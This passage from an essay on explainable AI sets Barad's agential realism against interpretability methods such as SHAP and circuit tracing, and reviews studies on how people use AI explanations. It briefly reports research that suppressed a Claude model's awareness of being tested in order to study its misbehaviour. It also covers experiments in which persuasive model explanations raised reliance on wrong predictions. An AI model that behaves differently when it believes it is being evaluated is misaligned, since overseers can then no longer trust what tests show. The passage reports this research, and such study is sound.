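*Posthumanist Performativity* (Barad, 2003) goes further, starting from an experiment that Thomas Young first performed in 1803. Light that passes through two narrow slits makes a pattern of bright and dark bands on a screen. A wave from each slit reaches every point of the screen. Where two crests meet, the waves reinforce each other, and where a crest meets a trough, they cancel out. Brightness is the square of the combined height. If each wave has a height of 1, the brightness is (1 + 1)² = 4 in the middle of a bright band and (1 − 1)² = 0 in the middle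 of a dark one. If the brightnesses from the two slits added up instead, the total would be 1 + 1 = 2 everywhere.

In the twentieth century, physicists repeated the experiment with photons, the smallest units of light, sending them through one at a time. The bands still built up, but they disappeared when the physicists changed the apparatus so they could tell which slit each photon went through. Light seemed to be a wave in one set-up and a stream of particles in the other.

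The physicist Niels Bohr proposed that "wave" and "particle" describe light only in the context of an experiment. The same applies to position and momentum. Physicists need an instrument with fixed parts, such as a ruler nailed to a table, to measure position, and one with movable parts to measure momentum. No instrument can do both at once. As Barad reads Bohr, each concept has meaning only in an experimental arrangement that can measure it.

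Barad turns this into a theory of what exists, called agential realism. The theory uses three terms in special senses:

- An apparatus is the whole arrangement that makes a result possible. It includes the practices of the people who build and adjust the instruments, and it has no fixed outer boundary.
- Intra-action replaces "interaction". Two billiard balls that interact exist before they collide, whereas things that intra-act become distinct only through their relation.
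- An agential cut is the separation between observer and observed. The arrangement makes this separation, and a different arrangement would make a different one.

In the which-slit experiment, the cut puts the detector on one side and the photon on the other, and the photon leaves a mark on the detector. Barad calls the whole a phenomenon and holds that reality consists of phenomena rather than separate things. Barad's theory covers everything, inside and outside laboratories, so Barad denies that it is an analogy from physics. In this theory, intra-actions "may or may not" involve humans.

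### Lens, mirror and diffraction

Morreale and colleagues find three assumptions behind much explainable AI:

1. The thing to be explained exists within the model.
2. Researchers can discover at least some of it.
3. The researchers and their tools have a negligible effect on it.

The paper compares attitudes to explanation with three optical effects and gives formulas for each. In these formulas, M is the model, A is the apparatus (here, the explanation method), H is the human interpreter and E is the explanation. The function φ_A is what the method does to the model, and ψ_H is what the person does with the result.

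A lens refracts light to give a sharp image of an object:

M′ = φ_A(M), with φ_A ≈ I

E = ψ_H(M′)

I stands for the identity operation, which changes nothing. The method passes the model on almost unchanged, as M′, and the person reads the explanation from it.

A mirror may give a distorted reflection:

M̃ = φ_A(M, A), with φ_A ≠ I

Ẽ = ψ_H(M̃)

The tilde in Ẽ marks a distortion. A is now an input because the method's own properties affect the result. People who think of their method as a mirror accept that their explanation Ẽ falls short of the ideal explanation E, but still believe that E exists.

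Diffraction is the spreading of waves that produces the bands in Young's experiment:

δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ)

Δ = Σ δᵢ, for all i in χ

E = Ψ_H(Δ)

H′ = ρ(Δ, H), with H′ ≠ H

C is the context, and i numbers the occasions on which somebody interprets the model. On each occasion, the operation D entangles model, method, person and context to produce one result, δᵢ. The cut χ determines which results to combine, and Δ is the pattern they form. Ψ_H is the person's reading of that pattern. In the last line, the person changes in the process, from H to H′.

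Nobody could calculate anything with these formulas, because Morreale and colleagues do not specify D, Ψ or ρ, and a heatmap cannot be added to a sentence. They offer the formulas as another way of engaging with the idea, but the notation fits it badly. M, A, H and C go into D as separate inputs, so they seem to exist before the operation that is supposed to bring them about, which makes it interaction rather than intra-action. A formalist could accept the first line as it stands, with M as a fixed list of weights.

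### Reading saliency maps and SHAP

A saliency map colours the parts of a photograph that most affected how a model classified it. Morreale and colleagues treat these maps as an example of the lens, because people assume the coloured region shows a meaning that was already in the model. They argue that the colours become meaningful only when someone says, for example, that the model has learned to associate this region with cats.

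The XOR network shows how a tool can affect the result. Many saliency methods measure the slope, or how fast the output changes as an input changes. The network's output peaks where the inputs sum to 1, as they do for (1, 0). The slope is 1 just below the peak and −1 just above it, but has no single value at the peak itself. Common software reports a slope of 1 for both inputs there, a figure that depends on the weights and on the programming convention of treating ReLU as flat at zero.

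SHAP, another popular method, compares the output for an input with the output for a reference input and divides the difference among the input's features. It changes the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect across the orders. The result is the only division of credit that satisfies certain conditions, so people sometimes regard it as the objectively correct one. Morreale and colleagues count SHAP as a mirror because it gives a flattened account of the model's reasoning.

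Suppose both of the lamp's switches are on, so that the output is 0. The table gives the credit for three different reference inputs.

| Reference input | Reference output | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the top row, whichever switch goes on first raises the output by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. SHAP averages these effects and assigns each switch a score of zero, although flipping either one would turn on the lamp. People usually average over many reference inputs, which someone also has to choose.

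This is good evidence against the assumption that tools have a negligible effect. The reference input plays the same role as the contrast class in van Fraassen's theory, and changing it changes the answer. But this is much weaker evidence that the model contained nothing to explain before anyone interpreted it, because once someone has chosen the reference, the same nine weights determine all the credits.

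Morreale and colleagues criticize circuit tracing more strongly, describing it as making approximations of approximations. They call the simplified models it produces "simulacra", Jean Baudrillard's term for copies without an original. But the original model still exists, and Anthropic's researchers tested their graphs on it. Morreale and colleagues' best evidence against the labels is that some features in the "Michael Jordan" group respond more strongly to Indiana Jones or air conditioners. This evidence also counts against their own view, because it is a fair criticism of the label only if those features already responded to air conditioners when the researchers named the group.

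Proponents of this claim are more sympathetic to contrastive explanations and interactive tools, in which the person's question is explicitly part of the result. They also recommend comparing methods, such as a saliency map and a test that masks parts of the image, and say that an explanation is more credible when different methods repeatedly agree.

### An interface that keeps its disagreements

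To show what diffractive explanation might look like, Morreale and colleagues imagine an interface for a text-to-music model and three people using it.

To find out what the model has learned about "sacred" music, a developer asks it for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, then changes "sacred" to "religious" or mutes the training songs from one region. Several people annotate the results. They might find that organs and choirs appear only when the training catalogue includes music from a particular region, and conclude that the catalogue carries colonial ideas about what sacred music is.

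A lawyer wants to know which training song contributed most to a new one. The lawyer tries different attribution methods and different parts of the training data but keeps the same seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. Morreale and colleagues cite research in which generative models with the same design and related training data often produced very similar outputs from the same prompt and seed.

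A musician defines concepts such as melody and texture, and trains probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations. For one passage, one probe confidently labels the strings as the main melody, another labels them as accompaniment, and a third detects background texture. The interface displays the conflict instead of averaging the scores, and the musician may revise the concepts or invent new ones.

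The musician's case suits the relational view best, because whether the strings carry the melody depends partly on what one means by melody. The developer and the lawyer are running something close to controlled experiments, changing some things while holding others fixed and comparing the results. This makes sense only if the model responds in a regular way whoever is using it. Their experiments would also be expensive, since properly removing songs from the training data means retraining the model. Morreale and colleagues acknowledge that their work is mainly conceptual and that they have not evaluated the design in full scenarios.

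In *Matters of Explanation*, Klumbytė and Draude (2025) suggest that people can understand AI through touch, materials and movement. They present an artwork that engages with AI through feeling, and a paper prototype from a workshop of a pinball machine for explaining large language models. Even if such objects help people understand something about a model, that wouldn't show that there was nothing to understand beforehand.

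Feminist researchers who study explanation also ask who is left out. According to Morreale and colleagues, Hancox-Li and Kumar want researchers to allow several interpretations and involve marginalised people, while Huang and others argue that an explanation method can detect only the biases its simplifying assumptions allow for. The zeros in the SHAP table illustrate this limit. Suppose x₁ and x₂ stood for two personal traits, and the model treated people with exactly one of them differently from everyone else. Comparing someone with both traits to someone with neither would not reveal this difference in treatment.

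### Abstractions with no common measure

Morreale and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Fazi (2021), who has a different reason for doubting that people can explain neural networks. In *Beyond Human*, Fazi considers deep learning as a kind of thought no longer constrained by human ways of representing things. Its abstractions are incommensurable with ours, meaning that the two have no common standard of comparison. In a passage that Morreale and colleagues quote, Fazi warns that opening the black box might reveal "nothing to translate or to render".

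Fazi takes the term "incommensurable" from the philosophy of science, which borrowed it from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. People can still approximate the ratio of diagonal to side as closely as they like, and the fraction 99/70 is within 0.0001 of it. Similarly, a description in human terms might never match a network's abstraction exactly but still be close enough to predict what the network will do.

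Fazi's claim implies not only that exact matches are lacking, but that people may never have been able to represent the abstraction at all. This is false of the XOR network, because anyone can understand an output that rises and then falls. It is more plausible for a large model, since Anthropic's researchers have said that many of the most strongly connected features in their graphs are hard to interpret. But the fact that nobody has described a feature so far is weak evidence that nobody ever could.

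The thesis also conflicts with the relational view in one respect. If a model contains abstractions that people cannot represent, it contains something definite that doesn't depend on their interpretation. In a later essay, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi says that language models construct "a representational world within". Morreale and colleagues define the position they oppose as the claim that a model contains something people can read. They could accept Fazi's view if they deny only that claim, but not if they follow Barad in denying that anything definite comes before intra-action.

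### How much the physics proves

Few of the thousands of works that cite Barad are in physics. In *Barad, Bohr, and quantum mechanics*, Faye and Jaksland (2021) concluded that agential realism is at best consistent with quantum mechanics and does not follow from it.

They argue that Bohr thought atoms and instruments were both real before interacting. He used "phenomenon" to mean what physicists observe when they bring the two together, not a basic unit of reality. Physicists choose which experiment to run, but Bohr wrote that they cannot then influence what happens under the conditions they have arranged.

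Other interpretations of quantum mechanics describe a very different world. In Bohmian mechanics, every particle has a definite position at all times, and a law involving the wave function determines how it moves. The theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, but it lets distant particles affect each other instantly. Faye and Jaksland also doubt that Barad can explain why a measurement gives one definite result, because on Barad's account the object and the instrument remain entangled afterwards.

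Agential realism therefore has to be justified by how well it works in each field. Researchers can check whether neural networks share the features of quantum experiments that inspired the theory.

### Reading a network twice

If physicists measure a particle's position, then its momentum, then its position again, the two positions are uncorrelated, because measuring the momentum makes the position indeterminate. Reading a network's activations does not change them. Someone who runs the XOR network on (1, 0) and records h₁, then h₂, then h₁ again will get 1, 0 and 1. They can also copy the network and run both copies on the same input, whereas no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Large models sometimes give slightly different results on the same input because chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Reading the activations does not cause this variation,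 and engineers can remove it.

The two cases also differ in what one can infer about events that nobody observed. If each photon went through one slit and the other slit made no difference to it, the brightness would be 2 everywhere. The experiment gives bands of 4 and 0, so that assumption is wrong. Now suppose that both of the lamp's switches were on last night and that nobody recorded the network's activations. The output was 2 − 2h₂, so the lamp was off if h₂ was 1 (output 0) and on if h₂ was 0 (output 2). Someone who remembers that the stairs were dark therefore has good evidence that h₂ was 1.

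Interventions also give the same result for everyone. When both switches are on, holding h₂ at zero turns on the lamp, whether people call h₂ the "both" neuron, call it the "carry" neuron or don't name it.

These tests show that a network's activations and their effects exist before anyone interprets them, but they don't show the same for the statement "h₂ detects when both switches are on", which also needs the concept of a switch. Morreale and colleagues could therefore give up any claim about the arithmetic and still maintain that explanations in human terms arise only through interpretation. But that position is much closer to interpreter-dependence than to the view that nothing definite exists before interpretation.

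### What careful realists would still dispute

Barad's best reply is that agential realism never denied that results are reproducible. Barad credits Bohr with saving objective knowledge, and defines objectivity as being accountable to the marks that things leave on one another. A result refers to the whole phenomenon, including the apparatus. In practice, a result is objective if anyone who sets up the same apparatus gets the same marks. SHAP credits can meet this standard. "x₁ contributed −1" is incomplete, but anyone can reproduce the result "x₁ contributed −1 relative to (0, 1)".

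A careful realist would say much the same. On this view, a network has definite properties whether or not anyone studies it, but each method reveals only some of them, so researchers must report the method and its settings along with the result.

Barad and a realist still differ about properties that no one has observed. The realist says that h₂ was 1 last night, while Barad holds that nothing has definite properties outside a phenomenon. But intra-actions do not require people, so Barad could count the network and the lamp as a phenomenon in which the lamp registered the value of h₂, and would then agree with the realist that h₂ was 1. Morreale and colleagues could not make this reply as easily, because every δᵢ in their formulas includes a human.

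Agreement between methods is easier for a realist to explain. Transcoder and neuron analyses both found an intermediate step for Texas between Dallas and Austin, and the obvious explanation is that both detected the same thing. If each apparatus helped to create its own object, the agreement would need another explanation. Morreale and colleagues could reply that both methods were applied to the same model, but that would attribute much of the agreement to the model, as a realist does.

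The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed testing whether something is real by asking whether scientists can manipulate it to investigate something else. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested in order to study its misbehaviour. If the method worked as they intended, Hacking's test suggests that the pattern they suppressed was real. Faye and Jaksland report that Barad rejects even this cautious form of realism. A follower of Barad would say that the pattern and the method belong to a single phenomenon, but it is unclear how their predictions for the next experiment would differ from a realist's.

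Barad's emphasis on relations is more persuasive. Faye and Jaksland note that it resembles structural realism, the view that relations are more basic than the things they relate. That view seems right for neurons. If h₁ and h₂ swapped places and kept their connections, the network would be the same, so h₂'s connections, not its position, must make it the neuron it is. But those connections are relations among parts of the network, and they hold without an interpreter.

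Morreale and colleagues' other main theme is responsibility. They argue that every method makes some interpretations possible and excludes others, and that researchers must answer for what they exclude. They also want people to ask who pays for the research and who can contest its results, and they observe that a few institutions dominate mechanistic interpretability.

The bank that refused Ana a loan has this kind of responsibility. With Ben as the reference, SHAP attributes her whole shortfall of nine points to her shorter time in the job. With last year's application as the reference, it attributes a loss of 12 points to her debt and a gain of three to her extra year of work. The bank decides which explanation to send, and Ana may wait three years or start paying off her debt depending on which one she receives. A realist can hold the bank responsible for that choice without denying that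 the weights had definite effects all along. Those effects would also let Ana rerun the model with the other reference and show the bank what its letter left out.

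## What explanations do for people at work

If the bank lets Ana change an entry in her application and run the model again, she can find out for herself what made the difference. Pafla and colleagues define explainability by this kind of access. In their view, which they call embodied explainability, a system is explainable if people can probe it, predict what a change will do, and repair misunderstandings as they work. Like Dourish, they look for understanding in what people do with a system, so a diagram of its internal steps counts as an explanation only if somebody can act on it.

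### A score and a chatbot

Pafla and colleagues imagine an urgent-care clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Staff use a score:

s = ECG + troponin + 0.5 × age − other cause

"ECG" is 1 if a recording of the heart's electrical activity is abnormal. "Troponin" is 1 if a blood test finds raised levels of a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. "Age" is 1 if the patient is over 65, and "other cause" is 1 if the pain clearly has a source other than the heart. Otherwise, each is 0. The clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores 2 or more.

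| Patient | ECG | Troponin | Age | Other cause | Score | Fast-track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin result pending | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | No |
| Troponin elevated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The same, but under 65 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| The same, over 65, with another cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | No |

The top two rows come from the scenario. A nurse enters the patient's details, gets 1.5, and changes one field when the blood test comes back. When a physician asks why the patient is now on the fast track, the nurse answers that the ECG is abnormal and the troponin is elevated. The physician can check this against the formula in a few seconds.

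The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the fast track and gives plausible reasons. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed from elevated to normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but that it would still lean towards the fast track. When the nurse updates the record, the recommendation and reasons change, but staff cannot trace the change to a fixed set of factors.

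This comparison slightly favors the score, because it sets how the score works against how the chatbot describes itself. Staff could also test the chatbot by entering the same record twice, changing only the troponin, and comparing the recommendations. But the result might depend on the wording and, unlike "troponin adds 1", it wouldn't carry over to the next patient. Pafla and colleagues accept that a chatbot may happen to describe such a dependency correctly, but object that nothing guarantees it. They think larger models might also qualify if people could inspect and edit some of their intermediate steps.

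The score has faults too. It gives a pending blood test the same value as a normal one, whereas the chatbot at least treats the result as uncertain. The patient's age also never affects the decision. An abnormal ECG and elevated troponin already make 2, either of them with age makes only 1.5, and no patient with another clear cause can score more than 1.5. The formula is therefore equivalent to fast-tracking anyone with an abnormal ECG, elevated troponin and no other clear cause.

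Staff could use the score for months without noticing this, because changing the age field does move the score by half a point. Anyone who works through the sixteen possible combinations will find it, so formal analysis adds something to hands-on use even for a system this simple. The nurse and the physician can predict what a change will do because the four-term formula is a short, complete and faithful description of how the score works. The same formula can therefore be both a full formal explanation and an embodied one.

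### Order in a waiting room

Another of Pafla and colleagues' scenarios, which has no formula, takes place in a clinic where patients hold numbered tickets. The screen calls 7 and 9, then 31, 27 and 44. An AI assistant displays the message "Triage override applied" and lists reasons such as stronger symptoms and higher risk. People start arguing at the desk, and the queue breaks down.

A senior clerk then comes out and announces that there has been a bus accident, so the next two calls will be emergencies before the ticket order resumes. She points to a banner that will appear during any override and show which number comes next. She also tells people to come to the desk if their symptoms get worse. Number 10 comes up on the screen, and people sit down again.

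The assistant's reasons may all have been true, but they didn't tell anyone how long the exception would last or what to do in the meantime. Pafla and colleagues conclude that an explanation can work by restoring a shared practice, without revealing anything about the inside of a system. They argue that a queue exists only as long as people keep to it, so the clerk's announcement helped restore it.

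Pafla and colleagues invented both clinic scenarios, including the chatbot's replies and the patients' decision to sit down. The clerk also gave information that the assistant had left out, so the story can't separate the effect of her public role from the effect of a better message. The same words on the screen might have worked. Pafla and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the assistant merely needed more data about the situation. They agree that more data could help, but only insofar as it lets the system take part in the activity as the clerk does. If every successful message counts as taking part, it is hard to think of a result that would count against their view.

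The queue is also a poor model for a neural network because a queue stops existing when everyone ignores it, while a network's weights and their effects remain.

### Experiments on decisions

Overreliance means following an AI system's advice when that advice is wrong. Pafla and colleagues cite a series of studies, from work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others to recent experiments with chatbots, in which explanations increased overreliance. People sometimes abandoned a correct answer after seeing a convincing but misleading explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes more mixed results. Some explanations helped people use AI more efficiently, and links to evidence could reduce overreliance even though few people inspected the evidence.

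A little arithmetic helps in reading such experiments. Let p be the share of the AI's predictions that are right, a the share of right predictions that people follow, and c the share of wrong predictions for which people give the right answer anyway. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

An explanation improves decisions if it raises a or c without lowering the other too much. Trust alone tends to raise a and lower c.

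Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written by the language model GPT-4o. They recruited 320 people online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Half of the participants judged whether students would pass a course, and half judged whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. In each half, one group saw only this, while the others also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

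Marusich and colleagues found that the explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy, although they had expected persuasive ones to lower it. But people followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. In an unplanned analysis, much of this increase seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong.

The formula shows how reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose that 70% of predictions are right, and that people follow 85% of the right ones and overrule 40% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 71.5%. If an explanation leads them to follow 88% of the right ones but overrule only 33% of the wrong ones, their accuracy is still 71.5%, although they now follow the AI 81.7% of the time instead of 77.5%. When 70% of predictions are right, reliance on wrong predictions has to grow more than twice as much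 as reliance on right ones to cancel the benefit. If both grew equally in the experiment, accuracy may have risen by too little to detect with 320 people.

The more persuasive explanations offered little benefit. People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive ones. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance.

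Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy was 48.5%, lower than if they had always copied the model. People who also read explanations from a language model reached 72.5%, and they were better both at accepting right answers and at correcting wrong ones. Those who read explanations by experts reached only 55.5%. The published percentages are consistent with about 20 people per condition answering ten questions each, so the experiment needs repeating on a larger scale.

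The difference between the tasks may explain much of the difference in results. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument and notice where it fails. A student's record doesn't include the final result, so someone who reads that a student will probably pass because she studies for ten hours a week can't tell whether she is an exception.

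Training can also make a model's explanations more useful. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen 3.6 to write explanations that lead people to good decisions. In a randomised experiment, people who read them were right 63.7% of the time, over 8% better than with explanations from other training methods.

### What the experiments leave untested

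None of these results shows that a faithful explanation would fail to help, because the explanations tested were not known to be faithful. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to give its prediction and then explain it, which does not ensure that the explanation reflects the computation behind the prediction. They selected cases where the prediction was the same under all three sets of instructions, so participants in different groups read different justifications for the same answer.

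The successes are not good evidence of faithfulness either. A good explanation of an LSAT answer is an argument about the question, so it can help even if the model reached the answer in an entirely different way. Similarly, training a model to write whatever improves people's decisions does not specifically reward it for describing its own workings.

Marusich and colleagues mention an experiment that comes closer, because it used SHAP, which at least starts from how the model responds to its inputs. SHAP divides credit for a prediction among those inputs, and in 2025 Martens and others turned its outputs into short stories. Readers of the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw outputs, but they were no more or less likely to agree with the model's decisions. Evidently, helping people understand a model doesn't necessarily change what they decide.

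### Recognising what a network responds to

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people for three experiments on two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They tested whether people find single neurons easier to interpret than the patterns across neurons that a dictionary method finds. The method is related to the sparse autoencoder, but its patterns can only add to a neuron's activation.

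In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or pattern, and nine others that did not. The participant then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first nine. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Network | Contrasting photographs | Correct with neurons | Correct with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any subject | 78.8% | 83.5% |
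| ResNet50 | Similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues added the condition with similar subjects because participants in the original test could sometimes pick the right photograph by noticing that the other showed the wrong sort of animal, without knowing what the neuron responded to. They say matching the subjects only partly solved this.

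The patterns were easier to recognise in all three experiments. With similar subjects, people recognised what the photographs had in common about 52% of the time for ResNet50's neurons and 70% for its patterns, assuming they guessed whenever they didn't recognise it. This is some evidence against Cammarata's view that neurons are the better place to look, though only for two fairly old networks. Colin and colleagues also extracted ten patterns from the photographs that activated each neuron most, but tested only the one that was most often the strongest. They therefore compared a neuron that responded to several things with a single pattern.

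ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when people looked at patterns, but there was no significant difference when they looked at neurons. This is a modest case of interpreter-dependence, so anyone who ranks models by interpretability has to say which parts people examined.

These experiments measured whether people can spot what a set of photographs has in common. Colin and colleagues checked separately that the patterns influenced the networks' outputs about as much as the neurons did. But participants didn't have to predict an output, find an error or make a decision. Doing well at the task is probably necessary for using such explanations at work, but far from sufficient.

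### Museum staff and a map of their research

How people use explanations at work is harder to measure, and the evidence comes from a few detailed case studies. Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization of Machine Learning*, describe a tool they built for a large natural history institution. The tool analysed descriptions of research projects and mapped them, clustering projects with similar themes, which the designers hoped would encourage departments to work together. But staff took the first version as a picture of how things really were, when the designers had meant it to suggest possible connections.

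Benjamin and colleagues then invited six staff members to a three-hour workshop. They worked in pairs with a printed map of 81 projects and four transparent overlays. The first overlay showed the five most important words for each project, and the second showed the most important words for each cluster. The third coloured in the clusters, and the fourth shaded the map to show how well each project fitted its cluster.

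The participants interpreted all this using what they knew about the institution. One objected that "zoology" should not appear in two clusters because it was too large a topic there. It was also the name of a department, information the algorithm did not have. Another took a cluster with geological words for the work of a particular department. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the pairs to build a model of research at the institution out of clay, string and pins, one pair decided within ten seconds to rebuild the organisational chart.

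The shading did the most to make people think about the algorithm itself. One participant pointed to the gaps between clusters as places where "the machine doesn't know where to go". But participants also thought the projects in the light areas, which marked a close fit, were the leading ones in their cluster. Showing uncertainty doesn't always help people decide. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the model's predicted probabilities had the lowest accuracy, at 47%.

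A single workshop with six people can't establish how often such readings occur, and the researchers looked for types of interpretation they had defined beforehand. Still, the workshop shows that a correct explanation can lead people to a conclusion it doesn't support. It gives no reason to think that the map lacked a definite meaning until the staff read it. Benjamin and colleagues knew what the algorithm had calculated, so they could tell that the light areas did not mark leading projects. They were less interested in correcting such readings than in helping staff reflect on the data. They recommend letting people combine several explanations and adding familiar landmarks, such as the institution's collections.

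### Police officers who replaced the predictions

For *In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) spent 31 months following the use of a crime-prediction system at the Dutch police, including 565 hours observing intelligence officers. The system divided the country into small squares and coloured those where a crime such as burglary was most likely in the coming week. Police managers rarely looked at the map and relied on the intelligence officers to explain what it meant. Until then, these officers had mostly searched databases on behalf of colleagues.

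At first the officers simply passed the predictions on. Each week they clicked through 168 time slots and typed up a list, which the managers found too long and vague to use. The officers realised they needed reasons for the predictions. One explained that if a square was red because of past burglaries, the police could patrol there, but if it was red because residents were wealthy, it would be better to warn them to improve their locks.

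They asked the system's developers for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction. The developers replied that the calculation was too complex for this and sent a list of the variables. The list was accurate but of little use to the officers because it didn't show which variables had mattered for any particular square.

The officers then looked for reasons in police records, and some of what they found concerned the system itself. Burglary reports often gave a range of times, such as 8:00 to 18:00, because the victims had been out all day. The officers concluded that the system used only the start of the range, which would explain why it so often predicted morning burglaries. Nobody could have worked this out from the system's weights alone, since it depends on how officers fill in reports. When the officers suggested another way of calculating the times, the developers defended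 their own method as the only scientifically proven one.

Other explanations had no known connection to the predictions. The officers added that an area had old locks or a rehabilitation centre for former prisoners, and they named possible suspects at the managers' urging. The developers had kept data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling, but the officers reintroduced it in their explanations. The officers also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, cutting the weekly list from an average of 28 time slots to five.

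The managers were much happier with this. Burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although Waardenburg and colleagues point out that burglars may have had other reasons to stop. The officers eventually replaced the predictions with their own analyses. One said of the system, called CAS, "We don't refer to CAS anymore". A manager still praised it for giving direction to police work.

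An explanation can therefore satisfy the people who receive it and guide what they do, yet have almost nothing to do with the model. This is a problem for anyone who judges explanations only by how well they fit into a practice. It also complicates a demand in the European Commission's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI, which *Please Explain* (Hafermalz and Huysman, 2021) examines. The guidelines ask organisations to explain how far an AI system shapes their decisions, as well as how it works. At this police station, the system's influence on decisions changed over time while the managers went on crediting it, and only someone who watched the officers at work could have noticed.

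However, it isn't true that the calculation was beyond human understanding. The system used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

P is the probability of a crime in a square, the x's are 47 variables such as the number of recent burglaries or the average house price, and the b's are weights. This is the same kind of formula as the clinic's score, apart from its length and the conversion. To explain why one square is red, a program could compare it with an average square, multiply each difference by its weight, and list the largest results. The list would depend on using an average square as the reference. It might also change each time the police rebuilt the model, which they did weekly, because weight can shift between variables that rise and fall together. And it wouldn't explain why burglars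 chose the area. But one officer had said that even the top three variables for each prediction would be something, and a program could have computed those from the formula.
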